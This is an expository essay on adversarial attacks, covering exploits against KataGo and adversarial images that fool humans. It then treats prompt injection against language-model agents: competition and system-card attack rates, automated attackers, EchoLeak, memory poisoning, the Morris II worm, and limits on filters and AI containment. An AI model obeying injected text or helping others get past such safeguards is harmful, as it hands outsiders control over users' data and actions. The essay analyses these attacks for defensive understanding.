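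Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversary programs solely to beat KataGo. The adversaries played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use its network to evaluate any position, but had no access to the network's weights. The first adversary exploited the rules for ending a game by getting KataGo to pass too early. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until its territory was safe, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

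The researchers trained another adversary against the protected version of KataGo. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. This works because KataGo's network badly misjudges the danger to groups of that shape. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is superhuman. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

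The adversary loses to human amateurs, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so little in its training prepared it for an opponent that plays badly in this particular way.

Although the adversary played Go badly, it had substantial resources for finding KataGo's weakness. It practised against an opponent that never learned from its defeats, and its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. Once the weakness was known, people could exploit it without those resources. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The researcher even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

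KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The new versions defended well against the original adversary. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each. The table combines its results with those of Wang and colleagues and a figure from *Beyond the Board*, the research group FAR.AI's account of the same work.

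| KataGo's protection | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| none (2022 network) | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| none (2022 network) | 10 million | 72% |
| ban on early passing | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| training on ring positions, May 2023 network | 4,096 | 47% |
| training on ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| training on ring positions, December 2023 network | 65,536 | 27% |
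| training on ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| nine alternating rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| a different type of network, the vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences cannot be ranked by these figures, which also depend on how long each adversary trained. The vision transformer was a test of one suspected cause of the weakness. KataGo's original type of network looks at small neighbourhoods of the board, which might explain why it misjudges large rings, but the vision transformer does not have that limitation and had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is training by self-play.

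Nearly all the successful attacks were variations on the ring. Human players handle the variations about equally easily, but training KataGo on one version did not protect it from the next. An adversary also won 91% of games at 512 visits with an unrelated trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Stopping a known attack took little computing power, but in the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks to train against took 18 times as much as the defence. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of finding attacks could eventually produce a robust Go program.

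By 2026 researchers still had no general defence, and it was difficult to measure how robust a network was. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences for agents trained by trial and error, using 432 versions of an attack that learns to distort what the agent observes. The versions that worked best against one defence often failed against another. Earlier studies had typically tried 30 to 216 attackers, so a defence could look strong only because nobody had tuned an attack to it.

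Losing at Go goes beyond a single misreading, since KataGo makes a series of moves that leads to its defeat. But the adversary exploits only a few kinds of mistake. Nobody has shown that it could make KataGo play a sequence of moves chosen in advance, which the third degree of effect requires.

### Pictures that mislead people

An attacker can't calculate how each pixel affects a human brain. But adversarial examples often carry over from one network to another, and they might carry over to people too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this with pictures designed to fool ten networks at once. To bring the networks closer to human vision, they added a layer that blurred each picture toward its edges, as the eye does.

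Their 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and had to choose between two answers such as cat and dog. The added pattern changed each brightness value by at most 32 steps out of 255, which is enough to notice on a screen. For comparison, the researchers also showed pictures with the same pattern added upside down. If the pattern only made pictures harder to see, it should reduce accuracy about equally either way up.

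People made more mistakes when the pattern was the right way up. Veerabadran and colleagues report what appears to be the same experiment, with an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points. In another test, the picture showed neither animal, but people chose the intended one more often than chance. One such picture was an aeroplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog. Viewers with no time limit were generally not misled, perhaps because they had time to compare their first impression with other information.

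*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, published in 2020, challenged the claim that people and networks misread pictures in similar ways. It re-examined earlier experiments in which people guessed what label a network had given to a strange image. Their guesses agreed only weakly with the network's labels, and the agreement fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and possible answers. Many participants seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

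Veerabadran and colleagues used subtler changes and removed the time limit. In one of their experiments, 389 people saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side. The researchers had altered one to make networks read it as, say, a cat, and the other as a truck. Participants had to choose which copy looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed an omelette. In other rounds they had to choose which looked more like a truck, so they couldn't do well just by picking the more distorted copy.

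When pixel values changed by at most 2 steps out of 255, people chose the expected copy 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network not used to make the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. Averaged over changes of up to 16 steps, people's bias toward that copy was between 5 and 7 percentage points. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary.

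The effect is therefore real but very small. Someone who used it on a million people might shift some totals, but could not rely on it to influence any particular person. The experiments also forced people to answer an odd question about pictures whose subject was obvious. Veerabadran and colleagues raised the possibility of making a politician's face look more trustworthy, but did not test it.

The effect was much larger when researchers designed the changes with networks that had undergone adversarial training. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people altered photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. With the largest changes in the main test, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose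 it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect. Showing the pictures for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

Gaziv and colleagues limited these changes to a Euclidean distance of 30, where two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart. Spread over the 150,528 brightness values of a colour picture, a distance of 30 is an average change of about 20 steps out of 255, ten times the smallest limit in the Veerabadran experiment. Random noise of the same size doesn't affect what people see.

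Adversarial training probably explains much of the difference between the two kinds of network. It discourages a network from using fragile clues, so an attacker has to alter features that people also use. The altered pictures often contain recognisable parts of the target animal, and a viewer who answers "dog" may be correctly reporting a faint dog the computer has drawn into the scene. In that case the method is closer to drawing with very few marks than to creating an optical illusion. Either way, the researchers had used a network as a useful model of human vision without access to the viewers' brains.

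A sender might also adapt such pictures to individuals. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generated pictures on the border between two of a network's categories. People tend to differ in how they see these pictures, and the researchers could adjust the network to reflect these individual differences using limited data on people's answers.

All these experiments also reached only the first degree of effect, because they influenced one judgement at a time, usually about an unimportant picture.

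### A program that steers choices

Influencing a series of decisions requires some idea of how people learn from one to the next. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) modelled this learning by training a neural network on the recorded choices of 484 people in a simple game until it could predict a player's next choice. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer this network, which stood in for a human player.

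In the game, a player repeatedly chooses between a square on the left and one on the right, and sees a smiling face if the choice earned a reward or a sad face if it didn't. Before each choice, the adversary decides which squares carry a reward, aiming to make the player prefer one of them. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it can't just give the preferred square more rewards.

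The adversary got around this limit by timing the rewards. It tended to put a reward on the favoured square when the player was likely to choose it, and it used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that one. Both squares had the same total reward, and every face the player saw was accurate, but the player saw a misleading sample of the rewards.

The adversary got 157 new participants to choose its favoured square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal numbers of rewards. Against the simulated player, the figure was 76.4%. Dezfouli and colleagues also report success in a test of withholding a response and in a two-person exchange game, where they trained one adversary to produce unfair outcomes and another to produce fair ones.

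This partly removes one protection human readers have, which is that a sender has no copy of them to practise on. A model based on strangers was good enough for designing a strategy that worked on new people, and the adversary kept updating it with each player's choices. But the game offered only two options and gave players little reason to care which they chose, and 30% of the time they still chose the one the adversary was steering them away from.

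The faces on the screen are a message because they only give the player information. Deciding which choice earns a reward is control over the player's environment, and any reward with a value of its own is a payment. Most of the adversary's power came from this control, which someone who could only send the player messages would not have. A company that runs a game, a shop or a news feed often has it. The adversary changed many individual decisions by making one option more likely, but it didn't dictate a sequence of actions.

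### Flashing images and seizures

Some signals affect the body without persuading anyone of anything. On 16 December 1997, Japanese television broadcast an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* with rapidly flashing lights. More than 600 people, most of them children, went to hospital, and several thousand more may have had milder symptoms. People with photosensitive epilepsy can have seizures when they see certain flashing or striped patterns, because these make large groups of nerve cells in the visual part of the brain fire together. Some people learn that they have the condition only when they have such a seizure.

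Japanese broadcasters adopted limits on flashing images the following year. Britain had already introduced limits after a television advertisement for instant noodles caused seizures in 1993, and in 2005 the International Telecommunication Union recommended similar ones worldwide. The usual rule forbids more than three flashes a second if they are bright and cover more than a quarter of the screen, with extra restrictions on deep red.

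Software can check a programme against this rule by measuring the brightness and colour of each frame, without understanding the story. Like the date parser, the check applies a short, exact rule to every possible input. It offers less certainty than the parser because the rule is based on studies of what usually triggers seizures and can't guarantee that a permitted video is safe for everyone.

The limits protect people only where somebody applies them. In December 2016, a stranger on Twitter sent a flashing animation to Kurt Eichenwald, an American journalist who had written about his epilepsy, and told him he deserved a seizure. Eichenwald had a seizure. A Texas grand jury indicted a man for assault with a deadly weapon, and in 2018 a federal judge allowed Eichenwald to sue for battery, a claim that normally requires physical contact.

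The law could treat the light itself as the contact. The animation still counts as a message here because the screen was no more powerful than usual, and the same amount of light in a different pattern would have been harmless. It did far more harm than a mislabelled photograph, but it gave its sender less control than the adversary had over players in the choice game. A seizure interrupts what a person is doing but doesn't let the sender choose what they do instead, much as a malformed file can crash a program without taking it over.

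## Language models that take data for instructions

Language models are an easier target for a sender who wants to control what the reader does next, because developers train them to follow written instructions. Prompt injection is text that a model should treat as data but obeys as an instruction. An ordinary sentence in an email may be enough, without a malformed file or a calculated pattern of pixels. If the model is an agent with access to a mailbox or a command line, that sentence can set off a series of actions.

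### How a guest's sentence becomes an order

Suppose a hotel manager asks an AI assistant to summarise the week's guest reviews. One guest has ended a review by asking any computer that summarises it to mention how charming the hotel's cat is. The assistant follows the request, and its summary mentions the charming cat along with the breakfast and the parking. This does no harm, but a guest with no access to the hotel's systems has changed what the manager's report says.

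The software around the model builds a prompt by joining the hotel's standing instructions, the manager's request and the reviews into one text, with markers to show where each part starts. It then converts everything, including the markers, into a single sequence of tokens.

The model turns each token into a list of numbers and updates these lists layer by layer, mixing in information from earlier tokens. In the standard design, the token at position *i* gives the token at position *j* a weight of

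*w*(*i*, *j*) = exp(*s*(*i*, *j*)) / Σ exp(*s*(*i*, *m*)), summed over all positions *m* up to *i*.

The score *s*(*i*, *j*) measures how relevant token *j* is to token *i*, and the model calculates it from the numbers at those two positions. The formula has no term for who wrote a token or what its author has a right to ask for. Training can teach a model to give less authority to text that follows a marker for outside documents. But this is a learned tendency, like a network's tendency to label certain pictures as buses, and a sender can look for inputs where it fails.

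Attention weights are calculated with an exponential, which is never zero, so every earlier token has at least a little influence on what comes next. Engineers can force a weight to zero, as they do during training to stop a model from using the words it should be predicting, but an assistant that gave the reviews no weight couldn't summarise them.

The model writes its reply with this same computation. To send an email, an agent's model writes text that the surrounding software recognises as a command, and the software carries it out. Nothing in the command shows whether the manager or a guest prompted it.

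The same sentence can be data in one task and an instruction in another, depending on what the owner wants. A review that says "tell the manager the shower leaks" contains an instruction, and the summary should include it. But if the manager asks the assistant to grant any reasonable requests it finds, the assistant should act on a guest's request for a late checkout.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers had already seen a similar attack, SQL injection, in which a website's visitors slip commands into a database query. It is named after the language most databases use. In December 2025, David C warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous. David C is a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on computer security.

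Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with gaps in it and supplies the visitor's text separately to fill them. The database has already parsed the command, so it treats the text only as a value, whatever punctuation it contains. A database handles commands and values differently, but a language model processes instructions and data in the same way, by predicting the next token. David C points out that training a model to rank instructions above data, or labelling the data more clearly, is an attempt to add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have. On this view, prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

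David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase comes from a problem programmer Norm Hardy described in 1988. A compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, ran on a computer shared by many customers. It had permission to write to the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the billing records. Customers could choose where the compiler saved some of its output, and one named the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

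The compiler was a deputy for two parties, and it used one party's authority to carry out the other's request. Engineers can fix such a program by making it use the customer's permissions whenever it opens a file the customer named. David C argues that no equivalent fix removes the risk from a language model. Developers should therefore assume that an outsider whose text reaches the model may be able to use every tool the model can. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

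Connecting a model to a tool adds the tool's actions to those a message could trigger. Training can make such a message harder to find, and researchers and developers have tried to measure how much harder.

### A competition to hijack agents

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with support from several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. For a share of $40,000 in prizes, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 invented situations. Depending on the situation, the model worked as a coding assistant, operated a computer screen, or used tools for tasks such as shopping or managing a home.

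Each contestant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email, a file or part of a web page, and tried to make the model take a specified harmful action, usually without revealing it in its final reply. In one situation, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A successful attack makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The summary looks normal, and the user misses the deadline. A log of the model's actions would show what happened, but these logs are long and few users read them.

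The contestants succeeded 8,648 times, or about once in every 31 attempts. Attacks worked against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly more robust. The contestants kept succeeding at a steady rate throughout, so they weren't running out of attacks that worked. Like pictures that fool several neural networks, some attack strategies carried over, working in 21 of the 41 situations and on models from several developers.

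Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single message. Contestants could read the conversation in advance and knew which action to aim for, while a real attacker would usually have to guess. In other respects, though, the rates may be too low. They average over every attempt, including those by beginners, and a few skilled contestants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Contestants usually also had to hide the attack, which an attacker in a hurry might not bother to do. The rates are more useful for roughly comparing models than for predicting how often real agents will be hijacked.

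### Figures from the developers

The models in the competition are now several generations old. For newer models, the most detailed figures are in system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, gives results for 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models, that contestants had devised for 28 new situations. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker had a 2.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. The figures were 0.5% and 5.5% for the previous version, Opus 4.8, and 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

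TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that in OpenAI's own tests, attacks made directly through the chat rarely worked, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. An agent that reads other people's emails and web pages is routinely exposed to the second kind.

By September, Gray Swan had added nine situations and 670 attacks to its test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that attacks on that model succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% within 15. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when it operated a graphical screen, where the success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3%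 for coding and zero for other tools.

Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts was 4.8% in September, more than double its July figure. The attacks had changed, and Gray Swan had also begun running Anthropic's models with safety filters that hand some requests to an older model. An attack success rate therefore depends on the model, the setup it runs in and the attacks used. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's replacement on 9 November.

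### The arithmetic of trying again

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

For Opus 5 in July, *p* was 0.002 and *k* was 15, which gives 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%. The measured figure was 2.0%. Rounding can't explain the whole gap, because a rate published as 0.2% could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.25%, which gives 2.2% to 3.7%.

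The gap is much wider for some other models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older Claude model, and VentureBeat for its successor, Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The tests differ, so the rows below can't be used to rank the models.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
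|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical screen | 17.8% | 200 | practically 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July test | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, September test | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September test | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |

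Repeated attempts succeed less often than the formula predicts because their outcomes are correlated. An attacker who has just failed has probably met a difficult case. Suppose that nobody could hijack Opus 4.5 in 37% of the test cases, and that 7.5% of attempts succeeded in the rest. A single attempt would then succeed 0.63 × 7.5% = 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 34% of the time, and at least one of a hundred would succeed 63% of the time. These rates are very close to those Gray Swan measured, though other mixtures of hard and easy cases would fit too.

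This is only partly reassuring. An average of 4.7% may include many cases in which a persistent attacker is almost sure to succeed, and an attacker who meets a hard case can move on to another victim. Sending the same email to a thousand inboxes costs almost nothing, and at a success rate of 0.1% it would hijack one assistant on average. But the successes would probably cluster, because assistants that use the same model tend to react to the same text in the same way. Most mailings might hijack no assistants, and an occasional one might hijack hundreds.

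Repetition also carries a risk for the attacker, since a run of failed attempts gives the defenders something to notice.

### What a fixed set of attacks misses

All the Gray Swan figures for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 come from attacks that people wrote earlier against other models. This favours the newer models, because attacks often work better on the model they were written for. Anthropic notes that models targeted in the competitions usually do worse on the resulting test than models that were not. Developers also receive the successful attacks on their own models so that they can strengthen the next ones, which makes old attacks a less demanding test.

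A real attacker can look at what failed and change it. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* argues that weak attacks reveal little about how susceptible a system is, and describes automated attackers that improve through feedback. One of them uses a language model to suggest injections and receives a probability score from the target after each one. A slight rise in the score shows the attacker which attempts to build on.

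Some methods don't need a score. SecurityWeek describes one that requires no knowledge of how the target works and keeps only the promising attempts. In an email task, it succeeded 99.8% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist such attacks.

The Fable 5.1 system card shows how much the success of injections depends on the attacker. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker called Shade on 40 coding situations using earlier Claude models, then ran it against newer ones in the same situations, with 200 attempts at each. It later built a stronger version by training for longer on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of situations in which at least one did. All four models had extended reasoning switched on, and the detectors in the last column check incoming content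 for signs of an injection.

| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

The older attacker failed in almost every attempt against Opus 5, while the newer one succeeded in nine out of ten, although only the attacker had improved. Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the older attacker, but much less robust against the newer one. The detectors cut the success rate against Opus 5 to a fifth, but given 200 attempts, the attacker still succeeded at least once in every situation.

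Anthropic regards this as a stress test, since real attackers can't normally practice on the exact situation they will face. It also attributes all the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 to the safety filters, which redirected about 64% of its requests to the older Opus 4.8. The stronger attacker never succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

There are two reasons to be cautious about that zero. The filters don't divert requests at random, so the ones that reached Fable 5.1 may have been easier to handle. Shade had also practised on earlier Claude models but never on Fable 5.1. Similarly, the Go program KataGo defended well against the original adversary after retraining, but less well against new adversaries that researchers trained against the retrained versions.

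### "May never be solved" and zero out of 129

When Anthropic introduced Opus 4.5, it called prompt injection "far from a solved problem". In December 2025, the NCSC issued its warning and OpenAI conceded that the problem might never be fully solved. Seven months later, The Decoder published an article whose headline seemed to contradict them. *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent had failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios.

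The main argument for the pessimistic view is that nothing inside a language model enforces a boundary between instructions and data, so nobody can promise that every hostile message will fail. This doesn't show how often attacks will succeed. Successful attacks could be so rare that most people would happily use the system.

The optimistic view is based on the July test of a whole product. Opus 5 worked inside Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, with a setting called auto mode. Auto mode adds detectors that check what the model reads and a separate classifier that blocks dangerous-looking actions. The attacker had ten attempts in each scenario. Without auto mode's safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded.

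Auto mode seems to account for much of the result. Attackers hijacked another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, in 29.7% of attempts without safeguards and in none with auto mode. For Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 31.5% to 0.08%. The test is therefore stronger evidence for the combined system than for a breakthrough in Opus 5, even though Opus 5 on its own was far more robust than its predecessor.

Zero successes also do not prove that the true success rate is zero. If no attack succeeds in *n* independent trials, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Attempts within a scenario are correlated, so counting each of the 129 scenarios as one trial puts the limit at about 2.3%. That limit applies only to scenarios and attacks like those in the test. A similar test in September used attacks developed against Opus 4.7. None succeeded against Fable 5.1 with auto mode on, but one succeeded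 against Fable 5. A note added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly states that observing no failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

The two views are compatible, then. Developers have made known kinds of attack on browser agents very unlikely to work, and they have no assurance about the next kind. Whether that is good enough depends on what the agent can do. A rare failure matters little if the agent only compiles restaurant lists, but for an agent that can pay invoices, an attacker may find it worthwhile to keep looking for the exception. (Whether anyone could prove that a filter or a separate channel stops every attack is a further question.)

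### Injections outside the test set

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. An outsider could email an employee, and when the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot could send the outsider confidential material from the company's messages and files. As with the attacks on iPhones, the victim didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

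Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed that such messages can affect more than a computer's files. They sent emails and calendar invitations to people who used assistants based on Google's Gemini. When the user later asked about their messages or appointments, the assistant could switch on an appliance in their home, film them through Zoom or give away their location through a web browser. The researchers told Google, which introduced specific protections. They then judged that the remaining risk could be reduced to between very low and medium.

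Criminals have begun to try the idea too. In October 2026 the email-security company Sublime Security saw hidden text of this kind in invoice-fraud emails. A person who opens such an email sees an invoice, but an AI system that checks or summarises it also reads the hidden text. The fraud doesn't require a takeover, because a person may pay the invoice if the software merely classes the message as harmless or calls the invoice routine. The emails are evidence that fraudsters think the technique is worth trying, but not that it works.

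### Injections that persist or copy themselves

An injection normally loses its influence when the conversation ends, because the next conversation begins with a new sequence of tokens. But many assistants now keep notes between conversations, and the software adds these notes to each new prompt. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that untrusted content, such as a web page, could plant an entry in ChatGPT's long-term memory. In one demonstration, the entry made ChatGPT's Mac app send Rehberger a copy of everything the user typed in later conversations. OpenAI then closed the route the app had used to send the text.

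This is the fourth degree of effect, control that outlasts the message. Deleting the original document would not have helped, because the instruction was now in the assistant's own notes. Saving it there also hid its origin. A model may reasonably distrust a sentence on an unfamiliar website, but the same sentence in its notes looks like something the user once asked it to remember.

An injection can also spread if it makes an agent include the injected text in what it sends to others. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated this in 2024 with a program they called Morris II, after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. They tested it in a closed laboratory on email assistants built on three language models. An assistant that read an infected message could leak personal data or send spam, and its outgoing mail infected the next assistant.

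The calculation used for epidemics also predicts whether such a worm would die out. Suppose an infected assistant writes to *m* others, and each obeys the text and passes it on with probability *p*. Each infection then causes *mp* new ones on average, and the outbreak fades if *mp* is less than 1. Twelve recipients would be enough to keep it going at the competition's highest rate, 8.5%, but it would take more than a thousand at Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1%.

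These rates are averages over many texts, though, and a worm carries a single text that has already worked at least once. If the recipients all use the same model in a similar way, *p* for that text could be close to 1, and two recipients might be enough for the worm to keep spreading. Limiting how many messages an assistant can send without a person's approval reduces *m*, which slows an outbreak even when nobody knows *p*.

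## Whether messages can be filtered or fenced off

A cap on outgoing mail slows a worm even if nobody can recognise the infected messages. Most owners would still prefer a filter that catches hostile messages before their assistant reads them. Researchers have proved several theorems about what filters cannot do, but the proofs rest on particular conditions, and a practical filter doesn't have to meet them all.

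### No program can judge every program

Some messages contain programs. A PDF file can carry scripts, and Qiu and colleagues showed that a prompt can in theory serve as a program for a transformer. A perfect filter would therefore have to predict what programs do. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in general, even for the simple question of whether another program will ever finish, which is called the halting problem.

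Running a program can't show that it will never finish, since a program that is still going after a million steps may stop at the next one. Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, gives a short proof that no other method can always tell whether a program will finish. Suppose a program called Halts always answers this question correctly. Another program, Contrary, could then run Halts on Contrary itself and do the opposite of what Halts reports. Contrary would loop forever if Halts reported that it would finish, and stop if Halts reported that it would loop forever. Halts is wrong in both cases, so a program that always answers correctly can't exist.

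Fred Cohen, one of the first researchers to study computer viruses, used the same trick in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984). He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs and imagined a detector that could always recognise one. A programmer could then write a program that runs a copy of this detector on itself and infects other files only if the detector finds it harmless. The detector would be wrong about this program whichever result it gave.

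Cohen's definition of a virus was broad enough to include useful software, such as a compiler that compiles a new version of itself. Cohen also noted that any given virus can be caught by some detector, although no detector catches every virus without error. The proof rules out only a single detector that classifies every program correctly.

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. One such property is deleting a hotel's bookings. To learn whether some program P ever finishes, an engineer could build a new program that runs P on a temporary copy of the bookings and then deletes the real ones. Because P can only change the copy, the new program deletes the real bookings exactly when P finishes. A perfect detector of booking deletion would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no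 such detector exists.

### From viruses to superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applied this reasoning to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any person. A perfect container would run the AI's program on a given input only if the result would not harm people. The paper describes a program that first runs another program and then carries out an instruction called HarmHumans. It does harm if and only if the other program finishes, so again a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem.

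That covers arbitrary programs. To extend it to superintelligence, they assume that such an AI must be able to run any program and that its input may be as complicated as the state of the world. They know that engineers can prove things about restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they think an AI meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change could not work under such restrictions.

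*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, disputes that step. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Likewise, engineers want to check one particular AI, which they could design to be easy to check and to avoid running arbitrary programs. A person with a pencil and enough paper could also carry out any program, but people choose what to work on for reasons, which makes them partly predictable.

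Today's agents routinely write and run code, so it is plausible that a capable AI will run all sorts of programs. But a container doesn't have to approve each program in advance, because it can let the program run and block a forbidden action when the program attempts it. HarmHumans is a single labelled instruction, which makes it the easiest kind of action to block. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a guard that watches behaviour could not be perfect. The difficulty is defining harmful behaviour precisely without also forbidding useful behaviour. An AI that does harm through a series of ordinary emails, for example, never runs an instruction labelled as harmful.

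Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that a practical check could have an arbitrarily small error rate, as long as it is above zero, which is a much milder conclusion than their paper's title.

### Filters that reject whatever they cannot verify

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, states that no procedure for certifying the safety of highly expressive AI systems can be infallible (never passing a dangerous system), complete (passing every safe one) and reasonably fast all at once. Designers must therefore give up at least one of the three, and for most filters with important jobs it should be completeness. These filters will reject some harmless things, but they never have to answer the question that Turing proved unanswerable, because they can reject anything they can't show to be safe.

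Linux, the operating system on most servers, has used such a filter for years. It lets people load small programs into its core, where a bad program could crash the machine or leak secrets. eBPF Docs' *Verifier* describes the check each program must pass first. The verifier follows every path through the program and tracks the values each variable could have. If a variable is between 10 and 30 and the program tests whether it is greater than 20, the verifier follows one path with the range 10 to 20 and another with 21 to 30. It rejects the program if any path might read forbidden memory or fail to end.

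Until version 5.3 of Linux, the verifier rejected every program that contained a loop. Most loops end, so this rule excluded many safe programs, and programmers had to write out the repeated steps one by one. The verifier now accepts a loop if it can follow it to the end. It examines at most a million instructions, and a loop of 20 instructions that runs 100 times uses at least 2,000 of them.

Others have made the same exchange in theory. Bergstra and Ponse (2004), in *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, replaced the question of whether a program is a virus with an assessment of its security risk, which a computer can always complete for a large class of program behaviours. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, proved that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They also proved that engineers could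 build provably aligned AIs from operations that are themselves provably aligned.

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle the halting problem doesn't apply to them. A finite machine that runs for long enough must return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever, so an observer need only wait for a repeat. But even a kilobyte of memory has far too many possible states for anyone to wait that long, so this doesn't help in practice. Gumbau Mezquita also proves a similar limit for a checker that has to cover finite hardware of every size.

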